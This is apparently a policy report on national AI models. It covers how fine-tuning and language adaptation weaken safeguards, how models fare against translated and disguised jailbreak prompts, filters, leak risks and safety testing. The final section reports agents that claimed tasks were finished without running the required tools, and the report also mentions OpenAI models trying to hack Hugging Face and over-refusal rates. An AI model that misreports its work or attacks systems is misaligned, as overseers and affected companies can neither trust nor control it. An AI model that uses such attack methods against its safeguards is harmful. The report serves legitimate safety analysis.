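Many national models are adapted from another developer's model, and the original safeguards often don't survive the process, even when the new training data is harmless.

### How developers adapt a model

Adaptation usually has two stages. In the first, continued pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a large amount of text in the national language. The model learns vocabulary, grammar and facts, but it still only continues text. In the second, instruction tuning, the developer trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Some developers add preference training, which teaches the model to favor the better of two answers.

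Most safeguards come from these later stages. Companies such as Meta release a raw version of a model, which has had only pre-training, and a chat version, which has also had instruction and safety training. Developers that start from the raw version inherit few refusals and have to add their own. Starting from the chat version gives them the company's refusals, but adapting the model may damage those.

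Some developers try to keep the original model's behavior by merging its parameters with those of the adapted model. *BYOL* (2026), a project on low-resource languages (those with little digital text to learn from), reports that merging helped preserve English behavior on bias and toxicity. Its developers doubt that merging alone can make a model safe in other languages.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

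In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and then sent them 330 harmful requests. After one pass through the data, the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Training a model on just 100 harmless examples can weaken its safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial test prompts that get a model to give the harmful answer sought. After this training, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7 percent. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent, so a developer that tested only for ability could easily miss the damage.

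Guo and colleagues think the damaged model still detects harmful requests. They found that the internal signal for refusing still builds up from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rises earlier and ends up stronger. The last few layers largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. This would explain why the damage is easy to reverse. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and making the model begin its answer in the style of a refusal halved attack success.

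Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why training on unrelated tasks does this. They assume that safety depends on a small number of directions in which the parameters can move. Training on mathematics, say, at first moves the parameters in other directions, but the curvature of the new task gradually bends the path towards the sensitive ones. After training for a time t, the distance moved in those directions is at least proportional to

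γ × t²

where γ measures how strongly the new task bends the path. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by λ, the sensitivity of those directions. It is therefore at least proportional to

λ × γ² × t⁴

If that bound holds exactly, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. But the result covers only early training, and the simplest version assumes the original model met its safety goals perfectly. Qi and colleagues found that further passes through the same data did not necessarily make their models more harmful.

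Researchers disagree on whether a developer can avoid weakening a model's safeguards by choosing fine-tuning data carefully. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that earlier work found lists, bullet points and mathematics did the most harm. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) preserved much more of a model's safety by leaving out the examples that would have changed its parameters most. Guo and colleagues instead sorted examples by how much they conflicted with safety training, and found that the least conflicting ones did about as much damage as a random selection. Filtering may help, but a developer shouldn't rely on it without testing the result.

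These experiments mostly taught models new tasks, whereas national programs teach them languages. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) taught the chat version of Llama 3 to answer in Newari, a language with few speakers in Nepal, using a harmless instruction dataset of 52,000 examples. The adapted model then gave unsafe answers to 32 of 100 harmful requests in English and 44 in Newari. When translations between the two languages, an obvious choice for training a bilingual model, made up a tenth of the training data, the number of unsafe answers in English rose from 32 to 44. The main results don't include a score for the original Llama 3, so they don't show how much of the unsafe behavior was new.

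### National models under attack

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, compared ten models from six countries in six languages. They first tested whether national models are better at answering questions about their own countries, since that is a common reason for building them. The 787 multiple-choice questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams.

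OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored the domestic model in three of the countries that most wanted one. It answered 88 percent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for Naver's HyperCLOVA X. It scored 73 percent on Thai questions, compared with 46 percent for SCBX's Typhoon, and 95 percent on Norwegian questions, compared with 61 percent for AI Sweden's Nordic model. Alibaba's larger Qwen2 model outscored GPT-4o on Chinese questions, 85 percent to 82 percent.

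GPT-4o is probably far larger than the Thai and Nordic models, which have 8 billion parameters each, so a fairer comparison is with Llama 3 8B, the model their developers adapted. Llama scored about one point higher than Typhoon, the Thai model, on Thai questions, and about one point higher than the Nordic model on Norwegian questions. Two native Thai speakers rated Typhoon's answers 3 out of 5 for fluency and Llama's 1, but the two Norwegian speakers rated Llama's Norwegian above the Nordic model's.

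For the safety test, Chae and colleagues chose ten harmful requests on topics such as crime, hate speech and self-harm. They combined each with 75 ready-made texts designed to trick a model into complying, which gave 750 answers per model. They left out GPT-4o and HyperCLOVA X and added a larger Llama 3.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful answers to the 10 plain requests | Attack success rate |
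|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon (from Llama 3 8B) | Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral 123B | France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | China | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic model (from Llama 3 8B) | Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral 8B | France | 2 | 73.6% |

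Chae and colleagues contrast the 15.6 percent for Llama 3 8B with 32.2 to 73.6 percent for models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic presence. That description fits Alibaba poorly, and its Qwen2 7B is at the bottom of the range. Alibaba's larger model also did much worse than its smaller one, so neither company size nor model size explains the ranking. Llama is the only American model in the test, and its low scores may reflect something Meta did rather than an advantage that all big developers have.

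The two adapted models are better evidence for the dilution argument, because they have the same origin and size as Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded 2.2 times as often on Typhoon and 4.5 times as often on the Nordic model. But Chae and colleagues don't report whether the developers started from the raw or the chat version of Llama. If they started from the raw version, they didn't remove Meta's refusal training, because that version never had it. The Nordic model gave harmful answers to half of the requests without any attack, which suggests that it had very little safety training.

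The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 750 answers come from 75 variations on each of ten requests, so a single request that a model handles badly can add ten points to its score. Models trained to resist the one attack method used would look safer than they are. The requests the study lists are in English, so the results are weak evidence of how Typhoon behaves in Thai. The models also date from 2024.

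### Safeguards in local languages

A Thai speaker who doesn't use Typhoon will probably use a foreign model, whose safeguards may be weaker in Thai than in English. A national model that does badly on a safety test in English could therefore still be the safer choice in its own country.

There is plenty of evidence that safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, especially in older models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies. In one from 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for languages with a lot of digital text. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that the same model's rate of unsafe answers could differ by more than 50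 percent between languages.

A model's safety can vary among languages with a small digital presence. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusals worked much the same in Belarusian as in English but were far weaker in Bashkir and Tajik.

The evidence is less clear for more recent frontier models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, in English and Hausa, a major West African language. Of 259 prompts that the models handled safely in English, 35 (13.5 percent) became unsafe in Hausa. But this figure leaves out prompts that were unsafe in English and safe in Hausa. The models gave 507 safe answers out of 1,440, so if half of the prompts were in each language, about 248 were safe in Hausa, almost as many as in English. More strikingly, nearly two-thirds of the adversarial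 prompts worked overall.

The best recent test of a national model is by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They translated 200 harmful requests into as many as 60 languages and tried them on Switzerland's Apertus and several foreign open models. They also replaced foreign references with local ones, such as the names of local groups, and disguised some of these localized requests with attack texts. Finally, they wrote harmless requests with similar wording, to catch models that are safe only because they refuse too much. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates:

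| Model | English | Translated | Local and disguised | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 0.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% |
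| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% |

The first version of Apertus was about as easy to attack in translation as Olmo, an American research model. The new version resists translated requests much better, but it refuses a quarter of the harmless ones, and disguised requests still work about a quarter of the time. The refusal figures are probably too high for every model, because human reviewers agreed that only 65 percent of the supposedly harmless requests were harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues work at ETH Zurich, and the Swiss AI Initiative behind Apertus supported their research, so they had no obvious reason to make Apertus look bad.

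These results weaken the case that a country needs its own model to get decent safeguards in its language. Alibaba's model did better than all three versions of Apertus in translation, and Google's Gemma did better than all but Apertus 1.5. Llama was easier to attack in English than in translation. A government that wants a safe base model may therefore gain more from carefully choosing a recent one than from training its own, though Apertus is only one national model and its developers trained it from scratch.

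Refusal tests also miss some local harms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B almost never complied with a harmful request in this test, but Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which it recommended toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa. Someone asking an innocent question needs accurate information about the product, which more refusals wouldn't provide.

The most useful experiment would compare an adapted model with its base model in the national language. Upadhayay and Behzadan come close to this comparison, but the original Llama 3 could not write Newari at all. Teaching it the language made it both useful to Newari speakers and able to give them harmful answers.

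### Restoring safety training

The simplest remedy is to include safety examples in the adaptation, or to add them afterwards. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with the chat versions of four small models. They trained each on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with general instruction data, and then used preference training to correct the balance. The table gives the scores before and after:

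| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Attack success fell below 3 percent for all four models, but their mathematics scores dropped by 7 to 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data partly caused the drop, so a developer with better data might lose less. Apertus 8B and Llama also got slightly worse on a separate measure of toxic language.

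Safety improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included, so a country with several small languages may not need a full set of safety examples in each.

Careful filtering can make up for having less training data. In Hindi, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. The review also describes methods that skip most of the training, such as copying the layers most important for safety from a well-protected model into one specialized in a small language.

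Another method, Soteria, adjusts only the model components responsible for harmful answers in each language. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that Soteria cut attack success in low-resource languages from 25–30 percent to 10–20 percent on one test. This improvement is not enough for a public service to rely on Soteria alone.

Attempts to repair safeguards can also weaken them. In another study from the review, researchers trained models to imitate a stronger model's refusals, and the success rate of attacks rose by up to 16.6 points because some of the copied answers were ambiguous. Removing those answers reduced the increase. A developer that adds safety training without testing the result could make its model less safe while believing it had made it safer.

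Developers of base models could reduce the problem by building safety into pre-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models trained this way with standard ones after further training on harmless mathematics problems. The attack success rate nearly quadrupled in the standard models but barely rose in the safety-pretrained ones. If this holds for language adaptation, one careful developer could protect many national models. A ministry adapting an existing model can't do this, because pre-training, the expensive part, is already finished.

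### Filters and local test sets

A developer can also leave the model alone and add a filter, a separate and usually smaller model that checks each request, and sometimes each answer, and blocks the harmful ones. Adapting the main model doesn't weaken the filter.

General-purpose filters often do badly with local content. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports a test of filters on prompts that people in seven Southeast Asian countries wrote in their own languages. The test used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Google's filter scored 51.8 and Microsoft's 27.9, while three filters built for the region scored between 89.7 and 91.0. Microsoft's filter hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt, so part of its low score was probably due to a setting that let too much through.

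The smallest regional filter, with 4 billion parameters, did nearly as well as one three times its size, and its small size keeps down the cost of checking every request. Training a filter can also be cheap. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one, ConsistentGuard, that outperformed larger filters after training on only 1,000 examples. But translating English data may not be enough. Naively translated examples made LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, perform worse.

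Filters work best when the developer or a ministry runs the model as a service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter off, and a determined user can also strip out the model's own safeguards. This hardly matters for a tax office's chatbot, because the public never gets the model itself.

A developer needs a test in the right language to find out whether its chosen remedy worked. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) provides 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses for Southeast Asia, all approved by native speakers. Singapore's program has added it to its standard evaluations, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). The benchmark measures whether a model can identify inappropriate content, but a model might recognize a harmful request and still answer it, as Guo and colleagues found.

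Neuwinger and colleagues made their own test much more cheaply by having AI models translate and check the prompts. They turned 200 English requests into more than 200,000 prompts and released them for anyone to use. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91 percent of the harmful labels, though most languages had only one or two reviewers.

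When the rest of the wording stayed the same, attack requests usually succeeded about as often with local references as with generic ones. But fewer than half of the requests that got past a model's safeguards in either version did so in both. A test that is only translated, without local references, would therefore miss many of the weaknesses that a local user might run into.

A government that pays for an adapted model could ask the developer to run such a test on both the base model and the finished one, in English and in the national language. AI Sweden would not have needed the attacks, since ten plain requests exposed the problem with its model.

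## How additional developers spread dangerous capabilities

A new developer can spread dangerous capabilities by publishing a model's weights, having them stolen, training staff who take their skills elsewhere, or bringing advanced chips into a country that later finds other uses for them. The importance of each route depends on how much a national program adds to what people could get without it.

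### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each of n developers has an independent chance p of a serious release or leak in a given year. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, this comes to 4.9 percent a year for 5 developers and 33 percent for 40. Over ten years it is about 40 percent for 5 developers and 98 percent for 40.

A leaked translation model is less dangerous than a leaked frontier model, but both count equally in these alarming figures. If only 7 of the 40 developers have a model that could do serious harm, the chance that at least one of those models will leak in a given year is 6.8 percent.

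Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose five of those seven are large companies that each have a 1 percent chance, and the other two are national developers that each have a 5 percent chance. The combined chance is then 14 percent, and the two national developers account for most of it.

The chances of a leak aren't independent, either, because many developers use the same software, and one security flaw could expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, where all 40 leak together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 percent, the same as for a single developer, but a leak would release 40 models.

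A 1 percent chance of release is also far too low for a developer that intends to publish its model, as most national developers do. Of the 50 national model projects that consensusdrift describes, only three, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, were clearly closed. For most national developers, the chance of release is therefore close to 100 percent, and the danger depends on what their models can do.

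### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning developers will publish too much if any one of them can publish alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why with a simple model.

Suppose publishing a model has a true value V to the world, which is negative if publication would do more harm than good. Each of N developers estimates V with some random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a developer that underestimates it doesn't publish, so its mistake has no effect. But the model is released if even one developer overestimates V enough to put its estimate above zero.

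Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would publish by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes by mistake follows the same formula as the chance of a leak. It is about 50 percent for four developers, 58 percent for five and 97 percent for 20.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

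A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before publishing when more developers could publish. In one version of the model, each of two developers should publish only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is more than 1. Developers could also share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an institution. Deferring to national law doesn't work across borders, because the government that thinks best of a release is the most likely to allow it. The curse is therefore particularly relevant to sovereign AI programs, which each answer to a different government.

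The effect is weaker if developers make similar errors, which is likely when they all read the same published test results. A more basic objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. They concede that history doesn't clearly favor their advice, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* highlights their concession.

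Most national models are probably useful and fairly harmless, and the unilateralist's curse is no reason to hold them back. The curse matters for releases that might do serious harm, especially because nobody can recall them.

### What a national model adds to Kimi K3

The marginal test measures what a new model lets people do that they couldn't do with the models already available. Since July 2026, those have included Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the license is restrictive, but the restrictions are unlikely to deter criminals.

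The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before Moonshot released the weights. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, averaged 11.

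The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, in about 20 cases. Kimi K3 never did, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test.

Someone who wants to break into a network and can already download Kimi K3 gains little from a weaker national model. Even the large South Korean models vary a lot in general ability. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Most national models are much smaller than these.

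Specialized models are an exception. South Korea plans to launch a cybersecurity model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). A model that is good at finding flaws in government systems could also help someone attack them, so it might add a lot to what attackers can do if its weights became public.

A model's size also affects who can use it. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A small national model could help someone who can't run Kimi K3 and doesn't want to rent a server that might keep records. But Google and Alibaba also publish small models, so it is fairer to compare a national model with the best open model of a similar size.

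The marginal test can also let open models gradually become dangerous. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more capable than the best open one, each can truthfully say it added little, even though together they added a lot. A government that uses the test should therefore also set a capability level above which it won't publish a model, whatever others have released.

### When national models could reach the frontier

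South Korea's frontier program is due to start in March 2027, according to Lee. If its model only matches the best Chinese open models, it will add little to the danger even if Korea publishes it, because anyone can already download the Chinese ones. It would add much more if it matched the best American models, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. Japan, India and Germany also have projects that aim to build frontier models from scratch, according to consensusdrift.

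The best American models became much better at hacking during 2026. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The institute then built Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

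The test made things easier for the models in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that limit the public versions. Turning them off is realistic for an open-weight model, though, because users can remove its safeguards themselves.

GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor on real software and hardware. The security company Irregular found that Astra had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 percent for its predecessor, although neither model solved any in the most difficult category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI now rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. By OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

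Open-weight models have been catching up faster. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best ones were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had, but it succeeded much less reliably. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the frontier's latest jumps.

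Falling training costs will bring today's dangerous abilities within reach of more national programs. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years and $12 million in four. Dozens of governments could then afford to train one.

If open-weight companies stay less than a year behind the frontier, they will have published models with dangerous capabilities long before most governments can afford to train one. A national program adds a dangerous capability only if it develops it before those companies do, or if they have stopped publishing their models. So the number of small national developers matters less to the spread of dangerous capabilities than what Moonshot and a few well-funded programs decide to do.

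### Stolen weights

A thief gains little from stealing a model whose developer is about to publish it. The closed national models aren't obvious targets either. Oman's, for example, is for internal government use, and anyone who wants a capable model can download a better one. Stealing a weak national model might expose confidential training data, but it wouldn't give the thief a new way to attack a power grid.

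Theft becomes a serious risk when a national program has a model too dangerous to publish. A developer that has always published its models would have to quickly learn to secure them. It would also be a new target, possibly with far fewer security staff than an American company.

A country can host dangerous weights without developing a model. A government that fears being cut off from American models may want an American company to run its best model in a local data center. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, expects that the United States might restrict where companies can keep frontier weights, because adversaries could steal them from a badly secured data center. If a company keeps copies at ten sites, each with an independent 1 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 9.6 percent a year.

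Keeping the weights in the United States and selling access over the internet avoids this problem, but the customer can then lose access at any time. After the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, foreign governments mostly worried that Washington had a "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI. Local hosting reduces that worry but increases the risk of theft. The best compromise may be a few very secure sites that several allied countries share.

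### Trained staff and South Africa's arms industry

People learn to build models by building them, not by obtaining the weights of existing ones, and one purpose of South Korea's contest was to give Korean engineers that experience. Skills can also come from abroad. According to CNAS, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support for Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM.

A program that adapts existing models teaches few skills that people couldn't learn from published papers and free software. A frontier program teaches rarer skills, such as keeping a training run going on thousands of chips for months. Its engineers could later take those skills to a military project or another country. There is little direct evidence of this in AI, but it has happened with weapons programs.

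South Africa began investing heavily in its own arms industry in the mid-1960s, when it realized that other countries would probably stop selling to it. The CIA's declassified report *South Africa* describes how the government concentrated on acquiring technology and production methods instead of components or finished weapons. The United Nations made an arms embargo mandatory in 1977.

*South Africa's Defence Industry* (Botha, 2003) reports that the country's arms production, in constant 1985 prices, rose from 26 million rand in 1961 to 184 million in 1970, 1,705 million in 1980 and 2,056 million in 1989. Imports fell from 81 percent of spending on arms in 1970 to 42 percent in 1989, but South Africa still had to buy some critical parts abroad.

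South Africa's arms industry had more capacity than the country's army needed, so the government looked for foreign customers. Arms exports rose from 33 million rand in 1982 to 347 million in 1987, in 1985 prices. In December 1984, the UN Security Council asked countries not to buy South African weapons, but exports rose from 56 million rand that year to 282 million the next. Some buyers were governments that the main Western producers refused to supply. One of the weapons was the G5, a howitzer that South African engineers had developed from a Canadian design. It was used in the Iran–Iraq War.

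The embargo was only one cause of this growth, since South Africa also needed weapons for the war in Angola. The export boom didn't last. Exports fell to 118 million rand in 1989, and Matthews and Koh describe a decline after the first democratic government took office in 1994 and moved money away from the military.

The case does show that trying to deny a country a technology can create a new supplier that those who imposed the ban can't control. A national AI developer with a small home market would have a similar reason to sell abroad, including to governments that American companies can't serve. South Korea's frontier program will have private investors, who will presumably want more customers than Korea can provide.

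But one large state company, Armscor, ran South Africa's export drive. The case therefore supports the fear that sovereign programs spread dangerous technology, but not the idea that small developers are the ones that spread it. A few well-funded national champions could do more to spread dangerous AI than dozens of small projects that adapt Llama.

### Computing power in more countries

Most new sovereign AI projects build or share computing power, and they now reach countries that had very little of it. Ghana and South Africa launched sub-Saharan Africa's first such projects in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS. Developers can use the same chips to train a translation model or to run an attack on a foreign network.

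A national supercomputer changes very little for criminals, because they can already rent the computing power they need. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Paying for that with stolen credit card details is easier than breaking into a public research center.

Governments gain more from open-weight models. An American company can see how a foreign ministry uses a model it hosts and can close the account. If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own chips, no foreign company can do either. The ministry may only want to protect its citizens' medical records, but an intelligence agency could use the same arrangement to plan attacks.

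Chips also remain usable after the project they were bought for ends. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 for its frontier program. Running for 25 days, they could provide the 6 million chip-hours used to train the larger Apertus model, and they would probably need less time because they are newer and faster. If the frontier program ended, the government could still use the chips to train many specialized models, and a later government might choose to train different ones.

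This route depends on total computing power and who controls it, so merging a country's developers would do little to close the route. One national champion with 10,000 chips can train a more dangerous model than ten developers with 1,000 each, unless the ten pool their chips.

### The danger of having too few developers

Supporters of sovereign AI can reply that the alternative is also dangerous. Stanford FSI warns that if a few American companies pull far ahead, the US government could gain unprecedented insight into other countries and leverage over them. If only one state controlled models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, it could also use them against countries that had no comparable models to defend themselves with.

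Concentration also weakens one of the main arguments for keeping the strongest models closed. AISI says the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix their systems. But defenders can make full use of that time only if they have access to the closed models, and a foreign hospital or power company may not get that access.

Other suppliers can help when a leading company has an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face fended them off partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder. This is a good argument for having open models, though they don't have to come from a national program.

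Adding national developers doesn't necessarily remove shared points of failure. Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 base-model uses that consensusdrift counted, so a hidden flaw in Llama could affect many national models at once. A model trained from scratch is more independent but may still run on the same American chips.

More independent suppliers make it less likely that all of them fail at once, but more likely that at least one leaks a dangerous model. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and a 1 percent chance of leaking a dangerous model. Adding a second supplier cuts the chance that customers are left with none from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and adding a third cuts it to about 0.01 percent. Each added supplier also raises the chance of a leak by about one percentage point. If being left without a supplier were as bad as a leak, two suppliers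 would be best.

Two suppliers in the same country wouldn't reassure anyone who fears that country's government. But if every government insists on controlling its own supplier, the world ends up with far more suppliers than it needs for resilience. A jointly owned developer could give several countries a backup that no single government can switch off. Its members would need secure copies of the model, but they wouldn't have to publish the weights.

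## Who tests the models that national programs produce

Only testing can show whether a national model gives people access to something dangerous, and a developer eager to publish has a reason to hope for a reassuring result. AI safety institutes do most of the outside testing, and a few private firms and nonprofits also do some.

### The institutes and their network

The institutes differ enormously in size. The office of Lee Jeong-heon, a South Korean lawmaker, compared his country's institute with three others in September 2026, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*:

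| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | – | 121.6 billion won ($91 million) |
| Japan | 31 | 60 this year, 200 eventually | More than 80 billion won ($60 million) |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 billion won ($17 million) |
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 billion won ($6.7 million) |

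The staff figures aren't quite comparable, because the Korean figure covers only the people who test models. But the gap in equipment is just as wide. The British institute has priority access to £1.5 billion of national computing resources, while the Korean institute has five servers, two of them rented.

Most institutes need a company's consent to test its model before release. Microsoft, for example, signed agreements with the British and American institutes in May 2026, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*. The European Union's AI Office has more power, because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

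An international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in San Francisco in November 2024. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK has coordinated the network since November 2025, according to AISI Japan.

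The network's members test models together, partly to find out which methods work. They have used two free testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and began with Meta's Llama 3. MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* reports that four members later tested models from Google and Mistral for problems with language and culture. These exercises are useful practice, but apart from Mistral's models, they have mostly covered models from large American companies.

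CNAS found sovereign AI projects in 67 countries. At most 34 of them belong to the network, even counting all 27 EU states, so at least 33, about half, have no institute in it. These include India, which has more projects than any other country, and the United Arab Emirates, one of the two biggest spenders. Switzerland, Brazil, Chile, Thailand, Vietnam and Kazakhstan are also outside the network. Some of these countries may still have testers. India, for instance, announced its own safety institute in 2025.

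Private evaluators could fill some of the gaps. METR and Irregular mostly test models from the leading American companies, but Singapore is trying to build a wider industry. *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* (Jeong, 2026) reports that the Singaporean firm AIDX has a database of about 10,000 test cases. AIDX's founder argues that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe service, which is a good reason to test a ministry's finished chatbot as well as the model behind it. The weakness of private testing is that the developer usually chooses and pays the tester.

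### South Korea's record

In August 2026, South Korea's science ministry said that the country's institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* adds that the institute had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models. South Korea should be one of the easier countries to cover, because it has an established institute and only a few large developers. In the United States, five companies were already giving the government early access to their models.

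The 42 evaluations took 16 months, from January 2025 to April 2026. Even if all six technical evaluators did nothing else, each evaluation averaged at most about 2.3 months of one person's time. That is enough to run existing tests and check the results, but not much time to design new tests or find out what a model can do when a skilled user tries to get the most out of it.

The institute published the names of the 42 models and the topics it had tested, but almost no results. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) describes the change that followed. In June the institute released detailed results from a test it ran with Singapore on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The test checked whether agents leaked confidential data during ordinary work. Some agents did their tasks well but handled the data carelessly, and some reported a task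 as finished without having run the tools it required. The report called the models A, B and C, so a ministry can't use it to decide which one to buy.

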